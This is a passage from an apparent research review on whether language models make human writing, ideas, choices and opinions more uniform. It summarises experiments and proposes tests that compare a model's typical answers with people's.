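The trend turned toward greater uniformity in all three, but this does not show that AI was the cause. The abstracts were already becoming more alike before the launch, though they did so nearly three times as fast afterward. The local news articles changed abruptly, before many reporters are likely to have adopted ChatGPT, so something else may have happened at Patch. There is also no comparison group of writers without access to AI.

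For a more direct link, the researchers used a detector to estimate how many texts each month were AI-written. They then applied a Granger test, which asks whether past AI use helps to predict the variance better than the variance's own history does:

v(t) = a + Σ bₖ · v(t − k) + Σ cₖ · u(t − k) + error

Here v is the variance, u is the share of AI-written texts, and k is the number of months back. If every c is zero, AI use doesn't improve the prediction. AI use did improve it for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not clearly for the local news.

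The Reddit result is fragile because the test uses 20 months of past data for each prediction, so it must estimate 41 coefficients from 62 usable months. A Granger test also cannot rule out other causes that coincided with the growth in AI use, such as an influx of new writers. The trends are consistent with AI making writing more uniform, but they are weaker evidence of it than the rewriting experiment.

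### Words that people keep using

People also pick up a chatbot's words and use them in speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened for unscripted speech, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release.

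To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they used a synthetic control, which is a combination of comparison series weighted to match the series of interest as closely as possible before the event. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the event's effect. This is better evidence of a cause than a change in trend alone, though it assumes that the two series would otherwise have kept moving together.

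In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a chatbot's words after a brief conversation with it, and kept using them after an unrelated task meant to distract them. So a model can influence how people express themselves when it is no longer supplying the text. But a change in wording, such as saying "delve into" instead of "look into", doesn't necessarily change the idea being expressed.

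### Ideas after the model is gone

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people to list creative uses for everyday objects. For the first three objects, one group saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, another saw seven general strategies for finding uses, and a third group had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before listing uses for a new object unaided.

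People who had seen AI ideas showed no clear lasting effect. In the final round, their ideas were about as original, numerous and varied as those of people who had never had help. Their ideas were not more alike as a group in the earlier rounds either, when the suggestions were on the screen. Kumar and colleagues think people preferred to come up with their own ideas, since they typically submitted about five per object after seeing seven. The suggestions also came from a pool of 20 for each object, so different people saw different ones.

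The strategies had a lasting effect. In the final round, the ideas of people who had seen them were less original than those of the unaided group, and each person's ideas were more alike. Kumar and colleagues report that ideas from different people in this group also remained more similar. They compared 150 random draws of seven ideas, but because the draws came from the same people, they cannot show how far the result would hold for others.

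This is compatible with Maier and colleagues' finding that a model could ask people questions without making their ideas more alike. Questions about people's own ideas lead them in different directions, but everyone can apply the same list of strategies in much the same way.

The final round used a new object, which also helps to explain the results. People can apply a general strategy, such as combining the object with something else, to any object, but a clever use for a tyre is little help with a bottle. The experiment can therefore detect a lasting habit of thought, but not whether a model's default for a particular concept stays in someone's mind. Testing that would require people to return to the same object later.

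In a second experiment, 640 people worked on puzzles in which they had to find one word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had received guidance from a model later solved a smaller share of the puzzles on their own, by about 11 percentage points, than people who had received no help. Each puzzle has one right answer, so the experiment measured skill rather than the range of people's ideas.

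In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested people after a longer delay. Of the 61 students, 31 used ChatGPT for creative tasks on days 2 to 6, while 30 worked alone. All of them worked without it on days 1 and 7 and in a follow-up survey on day 30. The table shows the average similarity between their ideas for unusual uses of objects.

| Day | Did the ChatGPT group have access? | Students who always worked alone | ChatGPT group |
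|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6, average | Yes | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the difference disappeared as soon as the students lost access. The gap fell from about 0.13 to 0.03 on day 7, then rose to 0.06 on day 30. A lingering effect of the lab sessions should not double over three weeks without them. Students may have used ChatGPT on their own during that time, or while completing the survey.

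Liu and colleagues report a highly significant difference on day 30, but the significance level probably overstates how reliable the difference is. Students gave nearly six ideas each on average, so a group of 30 produces more than 15,000 pairs of ideas, and one student's ideas appear in about a thousand of them. If the test treats the pairs as independent, the result rests on far less evidence than it seems to. A second measure in the study, how widely the ideas spread on a two-dimensional map, shows no difference between the groups on day 7.

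Liu and colleagues compared the students' ideas with one another, not with ChatGPT's, so the study does not show that students went on giving AI-like answers, although it has also been described that way. As in Kumar's experiment, the later tests used objects that ChatGPT had not helped with. If the effect is real, the students probably kept a general approach to the task rather than particular ideas.

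### Choices that an agent makes

An AI agent that buys books or reserves restaurants for someone can narrow what they end up with even if their thinking stays the same. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' choices with people's own in two studies. Both studies used a generic agent that had no information about the person and a personalized agent that had a description of them.

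The first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user followed, and the researchers compared its picks with random choices from the same pairs. In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150, and agents based on GPT-5-mini chose the same number for them.

Matz and colleagues call a set of choices distinctive if its items are less popular. They also measured how evenly the choices were spread over categories such as comedy and drama:

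variety = −Σ p · log₂ p ÷ log₂ k

where p is the share of choices in each category and k is the number of categories. If someone picks half comedies and half dramas when there are four categories, the variety is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. An even spread over all four would score 1. A second measure of variety was based on the personalities of each page's followers in the first study, and on the embeddings of the items in the second.

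The table gives the difference between the agents' choices and the human baseline, in standard deviations. A negative number means the agent's choices were less distinctive or less varied.

| | Generic agent, Facebook pages | Personalized agent, Facebook pages | Generic agent, catalogues | Personalized agent, catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of categories | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
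| Second measure of variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Generic agents chose more popular items in both studies, by a very large margin in the second. The other results are mixed. With the catalogues, personalized agents chose less popular items than people did, and generic agents gave each person a wider mix. The claim in the paper's subtitle that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity is therefore too general.

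Popularity is also an indirect measure of how alike people's choices are. An agent would score as highly distinctive if it recommended the same obscure documentary to everyone. To measure homogenization, the researchers would also need to count how many items people's lists share. Their finding does not rule out that personalized agents recommend the same lesser-known titles to many people.

People who chose for themselves were much less affected. Some saw the catalogue in an order ChatGPT had chosen, either a general one or one tailored to them, and others saw it in random order. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. Everyone could see all 150 items, whereas a chatbot that names five films doesn't show the rest. If an agent makes the choice, the user may never see any alternatives.

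### Opinions

Writing assistants can also shift the opinions people report. In a study published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text for one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues later found similar shifts on other social issues, in experiments with more than 2,500 people. Warning people that the assistant was biased did not prevent the effect.

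In these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistants a slant. The results show that people can absorb a view from suggested text, but not which views an ordinary model favours or how strongly. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they do not show how long the change lasts. If half the assistants argued for social media and half against it, opinions could become more divided instead of more uniform.

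Ordinary models may often default to taking no side. Jaques reports that extensive model use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. This neutrality is closer to a conceptual default than a planted slant is, because the study examined how people actually use models when they write. But someone can submit a neutral essay and still hold a firm opinion. Heavier users were also more likely to report that the writing was not in their own voice, so at least some noticed a difference between the text and themselves.

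### Whose typical cases spread

A default also fits some users better than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally specific subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in both content and style. The paper gives the example of a suggestion that names Sylvester Stallone as the writer's favourite celebrity.

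If essays from two countries become more alike, either group's writing could have changed, or both. Researchers can tell which happened by comparing each group's writing with and without suggestions.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the suggestions improved Americans' efficiency more than Indians'. We would expect this if the model's typical cases are closer to American ones. A suggestion that fits saves typing, but the writer has to reject or correct one that doesn't. An Indian writer in a hurry may therefore accept an American example despite having a better one in mind.

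USC Dornsife News' *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece in which Yalda Daryani and colleagues review other research on the subject. They say models favour a perspective they call "WHELM", for Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. According to the piece, models often give examples such as American holidays and English-language films even when people write in other languages.

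The rewriting experiment offers similar but weak evidence. Sourati and colleagues' programs more often attributed the rewritten texts to older people, men and Democrats. But those particular programs were trained on speeches in the US Congress, some from the 1870s, so their results show which members of Congress a text most resembles, which is a poor guide to whose culture it reflects.

### A loop between people and models

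*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) draws on findings like these to argue that, in the long run, language models could narrow how people reason as well as how they write. For example, models that reason in explicit steps could discourage intuitive or associative thinking. The paper attributes this risk to a loop in which models favour common ways of writing and reasoning, users adopt these, and developers then train new models on what people have written.

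The evidence they cite on language mostly concerns text that models wrote or helped to write, so it supports the first part of the argument better than the claim about human reasoning. Models also don't seem to be narrowing steadily, since Wright and colleagues found that the variety of factual claims in models' answers has generally increased.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Qiu, He and colleagues tested a version of this argument about beliefs. They propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and learn them again, until false beliefs become hard to correct. Their simulations with artificial agents showed that this loop can reduce the diversity of beliefs. In data from millions of ChatGPT interactions, they also found that the variety of concepts users discussed dropped suddenly after new versions of the model came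 out, and stayed lower.

The hypothesis predicts these drops, but simpler explanations also fit. A new version can attract different users or be better at certain tasks, so people may use it for a narrower set of subjects. It may also steer conversations toward its own defaults without having learned them from earlier users. To support the loop, researchers would have to show that the ideas which became more common had passed from an older model to people and then into the newer model's training.

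Whether such a loop runs away depends on whether people's own ideas change. Suppose that 60% of the texts that mention a typical tree choose the oak, and that models write a fifth of all new text. Suppose also that training squares each option's share and rescales the results, as in the earlier example of preference training. The oak's share in the next round of text is then

new share = 0.8 · h + 0.2 · s² ÷ (s² + (1 − s)²)

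where s is the oak's share in the previous round and h is its share in what people write themselves. If people stay at 60% whatever they read, the oak's overall share levels off at about 63%. If they shift to match the text around them, so that h equals s, it reaches 86% after ten rounds and continues to rise.

The numbers are invented, but they show why tests without the model matter so much to the long-run argument. If people return to their own range of ideas when they work without the model, as they mostly did in the experiments by Kumar and Liu, the loop has a limit. But those experiments lasted at most a month, so they cannot show what happens to people who use models for years or grow up with them.

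### Sameness within fields

Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI makes ideas more alike but disputes that the result must be bad. The first part of the theory explains why people rely on models. Someone will accept a model's answer when

P(model) · B − C(model) > P(self) · B − C(self)

where B is the benefit of a good result, P is the chance that the person thinks each approach has of producing one, and C is its cost in effort. Suppose the benefit is 10. Working alone has an 80% chance of success and costs 4 in effort, so it is worth 8 − 4 = 4. The model has only a 70% chance but costs 1, so it is worth 7 − 1 = 6. It is reasonable to use the model even though it is less reliable. The calculation leaves out any loss of variety for other people, which is the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser describe.

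Ghafouri then argues that sameness within fields could increase variety between them. Specialists develop vocabularies that outsiders find hard to follow, so a biologist may never learn that an economist has solved a similar problem. A model that restates both fields in the same plain terms makes their ideas easier to combine. Many inventions combine existing ideas, so society as a whole could then produce more new combinations. Ghafouri expects this only if people question and recombine a model's output instead of just accepting it.

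If AI narrows the range of ideas within each field, combining ideas across fields would have to become much easier to make up for the loss. Suppose there are ten fields with 20 ideas each, which allow 18,000 pairs of ideas from different fields. If people can recognize 1% of these as worth trying, they have 180 combinations. If AI halves the number of ideas in each field, only 4,500 pairs remain, and people would have to recognize 4% of them to stay at 180. That is possible if barriers between fields are high to begin with, but the lost ideas may also be the most valuable. Ghafouri cites research which found that very influential work tends to add a few unusual elements to a conventional core. A strong default is most likely to remove those unusual elements.

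No one has directly tested the theory yet, and in places its account of the harm goes beyond the evidence. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of ideas people produced after brainstorming with ChatGPT, and they report lasting similarity only for people who had seen strategies. Ghafouri cites them as showing that people produce fewer and more similar ideas afterwards.

### Resistance to sounding alike

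Some people may also avoid an expression or idea once they associate it with AI, which would slow the loop. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" became less common in research paper abstracts soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept spreading. The participants in Kumar's experiment who largely kept to their own ideas may have been resisting in a similar way.

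But people can avoid a default only if they recognize it as one. "Delve" became notorious because readers saw it in many texts by different authors, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to invent a toy or plan a wedding sees only their own answer.

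## How could a model's conceptual defaults be measured?

Researchers could measure conceptual defaults in two stages. In the first, they would send a model requests that leave something open, then compare what it fills in with what people fill in. In the second, they would show the model's default to some people but not to others, and test whether seeing it changes the options people name. Nobody appears to have carried out both stages of this proposed procedure for the same concepts, although published instruments exist for most of its parts.

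### Five tests of a model

| Test | Example of a request | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Name a tree. List ten trees. | How often and how early each answer appears |
| Rating | How good an example of a tree is a palm, from 1 to 7? | The rating of each tree |
| Unstated details | Describe a family dinner. | Details that the request did not give |
| First approach | How should I change careers? | The first course of action in each reply |
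| Atypical case | Plan a wedding picnic for six people, with no speeches. | Typical features that return anyway |

In every test, the model answers each request many times, always in a new conversation, and a group of people answers the same request, worded identically.

For naming, researchers could reuse the one-word census, with its modal share, effective number and surprisal. But one word doesn't show what else a model would suggest. Anthropologists ask people for free lists to find out which members of a category matter most to them, and Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, did the same with nine models. They scored the items by Smith's S, which is higher for items that appear in more lists and nearer the top:

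S = (1 ÷ N) · Σ (L − R + 1) ÷ L

Here N is the number of lists, L is the length of a list and R is the item's position in it. A list without the item adds zero. Suppose a model produces three lists of four trees. If the oak comes first in two of them and second in the third, it scores (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.92. If the birch comes third in one list and fourth in another, and is missing from the remaining one, it scores (0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.25.

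Wigler and Tsfasman collected lists for the 100 Infinity-Chat requests and compared the models' rankings. To estimate chance overlap, they shuffled the items among the models 1,000 times. The real overlap was greater than chance for 93 requests. It averaged 6.5 times the chance level for the 24 narrowest requests and 1.1 times for the 13 broadest. Part of this difference follows from the definition of breadth, because a request counts as broader when the models agree less. Still, asking for metaphors about time was among the broadest requests, although most single answers compare time to a river. A model can therefore have one strong default and many alternatives that appear only when it is asked for a list.

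They also counted items that are close in meaning to the words of the request. Models that all echo the request will agree with one another for that reason alone.

Researchers can use Rosch's scale from 1 to 7 for the ratings, and the model should rate every item that it or the people named. If it answers "oak" 95% of the time but rates maple just as highly, its default is much narrower than one would guess from its ratings. The typicality score that Rodriguez and colleagues used can't replace these ratings, because it depends on how many people gave a response, not on how good an example they think it is.

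Researchers can also ask a model how likely each option is, as a percentage. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open models assign probabilities to 300 American airports as destinations for a particular traveller. Each model's top destinations settled after a few repeats, but different models favoured different airports. A model can state an even spread and still pick the same option nearly every time, so asking for percentages doesn't replace asking it repeatedly to name a choice.

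### Details that the request left out

Researchers could measure how a model fills in unstated details by asking it for a scene or a plan and coding what it adds. Hamilton and Mimno did this for the lighthouse stories. They used a separate model, GPT-5.4-nano, to extract the characters' first names, their jobs and the settings. It had to copy exact words from the story, and the researchers checked that the words were there, which left it little room to supply its own defaults. Nearly half of the stories had a name, a job and a place that all came from a list of 61 words.

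A plan needs a longer form. For a family dinner, the form could ask who is present, who cooked, what they eat and whether they sit at a table. For a career change, it could ask about the person's age, their savings and whether they retrain. Two numbers then describe each detail:

fill rate = replies that state the detail ÷ all replies

modal share = replies with its most common value ÷ replies that state it

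Suppose a model describes a dinner 100 times. It specifies who cooked in 90 of the descriptions, and in 72 of those 90 the cook is the mother. The fill rate is 90% and the modal share is 80%. The fill rate falls if the model leaves the detail open or asks the user about it.

Researchers could also count the replies that contain all the defaults at once. If five details each take their most common value in 80% of replies and vary independently, about a third of replies will have all five. A much higher proportion would mean that the defaults tend to occur together.

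Some details are harder to copy directly from a text. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) offers one way to code such details for characters in stories. It compares characters written by people with characters written by models on eight traits, such as whether a character is literal or symbolic and whether they change. The models' characters were more often stylized and less often literal, and they changed more often. Coding these traits takes judgement, so at least two coders should work independently, without knowing who wrote each text.

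### First approaches to a problem

First approaches are easiest to study when researchers know every possible answer. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) used puzzles with three to eight correct solutions, such as making 24 from four given numbers. 521 people took part, and three models each attempted every puzzle 100 times. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of the correct solutions with the same formula Matz and colleagues used for the spread of people's choices over categories. A score of 0 means all the answers are the same, and 1 means all the solutions are equally common.

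| Puzzles | People | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Average of all five kinds | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

People's solutions were more varied than any model's on all five kinds of puzzle, though the gap between people and Gemini was small in arithmetic. This study includes matched human answers, which the studies of Infinity-Chat lack. But people have no personal reasons to prefer one sudoku move over another, so the results may not carry over to choices about weddings or careers.

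A model may rarely give an answer because it can't produce it or because it favours another. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) used logic puzzles to separate these explanations. When a puzzle had six solutions, four open models gave their favourite in 58% to 72% of their correct answers, compared with the 26% they would expect from random choice. Hou and Tang then added facts until only one solution remained. In the main puzzles, the models found even the solutions they had rarely chosen 95% to 100% of the time on average. This shows that models can produce answers they rarely give, but because the added facts also make a puzzle easier, it doesn't show that the models had considered those solutions before. Researchers could test advice about a career change in the same way, by adding that the person has no money for retraining and checking whether the model suggests a sensible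 alternative.

Most requests for advice have no complete list of possible answers. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) works without one by comparing a model's plan for an image with the solutions that recur in other models' plans for the same brief. As with surprisal in the census, the baseline excludes the model being tested. The comparison can identify a plan that reads well but that many other models would also give.

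*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares four models' replies to 11,565 online posts about personal problems with the reply to each post that other users rated highest. Where the users recommended leaving a partner, the models tended to recommend communication and working through problems. This suggests that the models have a default approach, though the highest-rated reply is only one answer, chosen by vote. Researchers would need many people's replies to each post to find out whether the models' advice is also narrower than people's.

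### Persistence in atypical cases

The last test begins with a case that is clearly not the default, such as the picnic for six. Researchers then count how often typical features return:

persistence = share of replies with the feature when the case is atypical ÷ share when the request is open

If a cake appears in 90% of open wedding plans and in 60% of the plans for a picnic, its persistence is 0.67. A cake is reasonable at a picnic, so the researchers also need to know how often people include one. But the request ruled out speeches, so any plan that includes them contains an error.

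The published tests of this kind mostly use images. *FREAK* (2026) describes a systematic way to create atypical cases by changing one attribute of an object, such as giving a fox square ears. *SABRE* (2026) includes a test of whether models that read images rely on the picture or on what is usually true. In one edited picture, a toaster replaces the microscope in a laboratory. The model has to say whether each object is visible in the original picture and in the edited one. The correct answers are reversed between the two, so a model that always says the microscope is visible gets the edited picture wrong.

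A persistence test should request a specific unusual feature, such as a car with three wheels, rather than just something new, so that anyone can check the result. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) reports that leading image generators still drew regular cars and fruit when asked for a "creative" or "new type of" object, but a slightly unusual car might satisfy such a vague request. The paper promotes another method and offers only example pictures as evidence, so it doesn't show how often this happens. No comparable test appears to exist for written plans.

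### An experiment with users

In the second stage, researchers would randomly divide people into three groups and give everyone the same open request. The first group would see no example, the second would see the model's default, and each person in the third would see an option drawn at random from other people's earlier unaided answers. All examples would have the same length and format, with no source labels. Participants would then write down every option they would seriously consider and choose one.

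People in the third group also see examples, but these differ from person to person. This group is needed because any example can cause fixation. If the second group's answers are less varied than the first's, the third group helps show whether that is because people saw an example at all or because they all saw the same one.

The two main results are uptake and displacement:

uptake = share who name the shown option after seeing it − share who name it unaided

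displacement of another option = share who name it unaided − share who name it after seeing the shown option

In an invented case with four options, the second group sees only option A, the model's most common answer. The table shows people's final choices.

| Option | People unaided | Model | People who saw A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 10% |
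| D | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| **Effective number** | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The uptake of A is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. The displacement is 15 points for B, 10 for C and 5 for D. Each of them lost half of its share, so half of the people who would have chosen another option chose A instead. The effective number of options fell by 1.1, a little under half of the difference between unaided people and the model.

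Suppose that people in the third group also adopt whichever example they see half of the time. Of those who saw B, 65% choose it (the half who adopt it, plus 30% of the rest), an uptake of 35 points, so they are at least as influenced as those who saw A. Yet the third group as a whole still divides 40/30/20/10, and its effective number stays at 3.6. In this case, all of the second group's loss of variety comes from everyone seeing the same option.

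Real people may adopt a common option more readily than an odd one. The third group's effective number might then be 3.2. Seeing any example would account for 0.4 of the total fall of 1.1, and everyone seeing the same one would account for the other 0.7. The researchers can also compare people in the second group with those in the third who happened to see A. If 70% of both choose A, then whether the example came from a model or a person made no difference to how often people chose it.

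When each person makes only one choice, total displacement always equals uptake, because every extra vote for A is a vote that another option lost. In the lists of options, the two can differ. Suppose that 80% of unaided people list A, 60% B, 40% C and 20% D, an average of two options each. If everyone who sees A lists it and the other figures stay the same, uptake is 20 points and displacement is zero. Some people have added A to their lists, and the other options are listed as often as before. If the other three fall to 45%, 30% and 15%, people consider slightly fewer options on average, and the options they list less often are the ones the model did not show.

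A large effect would be easier to detect than a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70%, the researchers would need about 40 people per group. For a rise from 40% to 50%, they would need almost 400 per group. Each participant can answer requests about several concepts, so the researchers wouldn't have to recruit new people for each concept.

### Who uses the model, and why

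Outside an experiment, people can choose not to use a model. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) tests whether having that choice affects the variety of a group's work. In its main experiments, participants in the AI groups had to use the AI, and the researchers mixed their work with that of unassisted people to represent partial adoption. In another experiment, participants could decline the AI's help. Variety was similar in both setups when the rate of AI use was the same, even though people who accept help may differ from those who decline it.

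That result supports a simple way to apply the invented case to a wider population. If a fraction a of people see the default,

overall share = a × share among people who saw it + (1 − a) × share among unaided people

If half of the people use the model, A's share is 55% and the effective number is 3.1, compared with 2.5 if everyone uses it.

Motivation also affects how much people adopt from a model. In one experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who had an incentive to diversify kept less of the AI's text than the comparison group (a median adoption score of 0.67, compared with 0.87), and their final texts were much more varied. An experiment that pays people to be original could therefore underestimate how often users adopt a default when they simply want a decent plan. In the same paper, people with more experience of AI tended to rely more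 on its suggestions.

Researchers could also ask people for an idea before and after they see the example. Maier and colleagues did this in an exploratory analysis and measured how far each idea was from the average of everyone's initial ideas. The distance fell by 0.09 when the model led and by 0.03 when it made suggestions, but rose by 0.07 when it asked questions. However, the distance would also rise if everyone moved to the same unusual idea, even though the group's ideas had become more alike. People may also stick to an idea they have already written down. The main comparison should therefore be between separate groups, using uptake and the effective number as measures.

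### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have measured how often a model gives each option for a concept and then randomly assigned people to see the most common one. Agarwal and colleagues came closest in their experiment with Indian and American writers. When people wrote about a favourite festival, the AI's first suggestion was always Christmas. Among the Indian participants, three of the 24 without suggestions (12.5%) wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 with them (13.9%).

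The uptake was therefore 1.4 points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +19 points, which is consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one. For food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, but it appeared in three essays with AI. If the groups were the same size as for festivals, all three would fall in the larger group by chance about one time in five.

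Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for strong conclusions, and that participants often passed over the first suggestion in favour of what they preferred. The experiment also had no group that saw varied human examples. It shows that researchers can measure uptake in ordinary writing, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

### Wording, language and order

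A small change in wording can greatly change how often models give their default answer. In the census, Parikh found that "diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", just ahead of "sapphire" at 27%. When the request was for "a precious stone", the wording in the American norms, 88% of the answers were "diamond". The second figure comes from an earlier set of 44 models, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Comparing models' answers to "Name a gemstone" with people's answers in the norms would therefore mean comparing answers to two different questions. Researchers should use several wordings of each request and report how much the results vary.

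When two answers are nearly tied, the most common one can also change over time. Parikh repeated 31 requests with 41 models after two or three months and found that the most common gemstone had changed from sapphire to diamond and the most common insect from ant to butterfly. Overall, the difference between the earlier and later answers was only slightly larger than the difference between two random halves of the same data.

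A default measured in English may not apply to people who use the model in another language. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that when models had to pick a word in 44 languages, "serendipity" was the favourite only in English. The favourite was the word for sun in Spanish and Russian, the word for peace in Arabic and Hebrew, and the word for cat in Japanese and Polish.

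The order of a list in a request can determine the answer. When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the values in their puzzles, the predicted solution's share of the answers rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that mirroring a puzzle or highlighting squares also affected models more than people, but people's answers depended more on the puzzle they had just solved. An experiment should therefore vary the order of options for models and the order of concepts for people.

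The choice of model can affect results more than the wording of the prompt. Huang and colleagues had models assign probabilities to a fixed list of airports. When they changed details of the prompt, a model's two sets of probabilities differed by 0.13 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 means identical. Llama models of different sizes differed from each other by 0.36 to 0.50. Wording may matter more in an open request than with a fixed list, but the result is a good reason to test several models as well as several wordings.

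### Comparing models with people

Rodriguez and colleagues compared 100 runs of one model with 100 people, which shows what 100 users would get from that model. It doesn't show whether the model's range is narrower than a single person's, since nobody asked the same person 100 times. For a claim about a whole society, researchers should weight each model by how many people use it. Parikh's census counts a little-used model as much as a popular one.

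The temperature setting had no effect on nearly half of the models in the census, so researchers can't use the setting to find out how much of the variety in those models' answers comes from random sampling.

The human answers also need to be recent and come from a wide range of people, unlike the American norms of 2004. To prevent participants from submitting chatbots' answers, researchers could have them name options aloud, as Banks and Connell did, or supervise them in person.

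The variety of a model's answers should be compared with the variety of people's answers rather than with random choice. Matz and colleagues found that people's own choices of books and films were less varied than random ones, so a model can be less varied than random choice and still be as varied as people. The comparison should also use the same number of answers from people and from the model, because small samples make answers look more concentrated. When a puzzle has two equally likely solutions, the more frequent one will make up about 57% of 32 answers on average, because one usually comes up more often by chance.

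### Coders with the same defaults

A coder may have the same typical case in mind as the model. If a description says only that a family ate dinner, a coder who thinks of dinner as a meal at a table might record that the family sat at one. A language model coding another model's answers could easily make the same mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that it is circular to have language models judge how similar model-written texts are, since models tend to prefer text that resembles their own.

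*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) tests whether programs that score images rate a typical but wrong picture above a correct but less typical one. For the request "a bird on a red box", the correct picture might show a penguin on a red box and the wrong one a robin on a blue box. A program that scores the robin higher is responding to typicality instead of the request.

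The same idea works for text. Researchers could write 50 descriptions of dinners in which the family eats standing up, or that don't say whether they sit or stand, and mix them with the model's answers. If coders often record a table for these descriptions, they are supplying the default themselves. Using coders from several countries would also help, because they are less likely to agree on what a normal dinner looks like.

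### What would refute the worry?

A clear failure at any step of the argument would refute the worry for the concepts tested. For example, if people asked with the same wordings gave answers as concentrated as the models' and favoured the same cases, then models would not be favouring particular cases more than people do.

Uptake close to zero would mean that users were not adopting the defaults. Researchers should decide beforehand the smallest effect that would matter, since an inconclusive result like the one for Christmas doesn't show whether users adopt the defaults. If they chose 5 percentage points, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 5 to show that uptake was negligible. For an option that 40% of people name unaided, the study would need at least 740 people in each group, even if the true uptake were zero.

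The shared default would not be narrowing the group's range if the people who saw it had as many different options, both in their lists and in their final choices, as the people who saw different human examples. The lists alone would not be enough, because people could consider just as many kinds of wedding as before and still nearly all choose the one the model suggested.

The concepts should include some that matter to people, because someone who doesn't care about trees may accept "oak" but reject a wedding plan that doesn't suit them. Participants should also return a week later and answer the same requests without an example. If they gave their original range of answers again, the model would have narrowed their choices that day, but there would be no sign of a lasting effect on what they can think of.

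## What widens the range, and when is the default better?

A model's default is often its best single answer, especially when the user wants a fact, a clear example or a plan that would suit most people. It is less useful when the choice is personal, or when the user wants something that other people won't have. Several methods produce more varied answers, but each has drawbacks. Asking for several answers at once seems to work better than asking for an unusual one, because the model often responds to that request with another default.

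### The case for defaults

People recognize typical examples quickly, so a teacher who needs a fruit for a lesson is probably better off with an apple than a plum. Programmers benefit from a conventional solution because their colleagues will recognize it. People also don't want first-aid advice to vary for the sake of variety.

A typical answer is also the best guess when the model knows nothing about the user. Suppose that four kinds of wedding, A to D, suit 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of couples, and that a model suggests only one. If it always suggests A, 40% of couples get a plan that suits them. If it varies its suggestions in proportion to couples' tastes, the chance of a match is

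0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

The varied model reflects the full range of couples' tastes, but fewer couples get what they want. This holds for any set of percentages unless all the options are equally popular.

More variety can also mean lower quality. People preferred GPT-4's product ideas to students' ideas, even though GPT-4's were more alike. Some of the variety that post-training removes is wrong answers, and some of the rarest answers in the one-word census did not belong to their category.

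Finally, a default is easy to correct if the user notices it. A couple who dislike speeches can cross them out of a wedding plan, which takes less effort than writing a plan from scratch. When people come up with options on their own, they also think of only a few, mostly common and good, which usually serves them well.

### When users need to see alternatives

The calculation above assumes that the model gives only one answer. If it shows couples both A and B, 70% of them see something that suits them, and adding C raises this to 90%. A short list therefore does better than either a fixed default or a random choice. The model could also ask the couple what kind of wedding they want, though this takes one more message.

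The most common option is also the one that users are most likely to have thought of already. Suppose that 80% of couples think of A without help, 60% think of B, 40% of C and 20% of D. If what people think of is unrelated to what suits them, the chance that a suggestion is both suitable and new is

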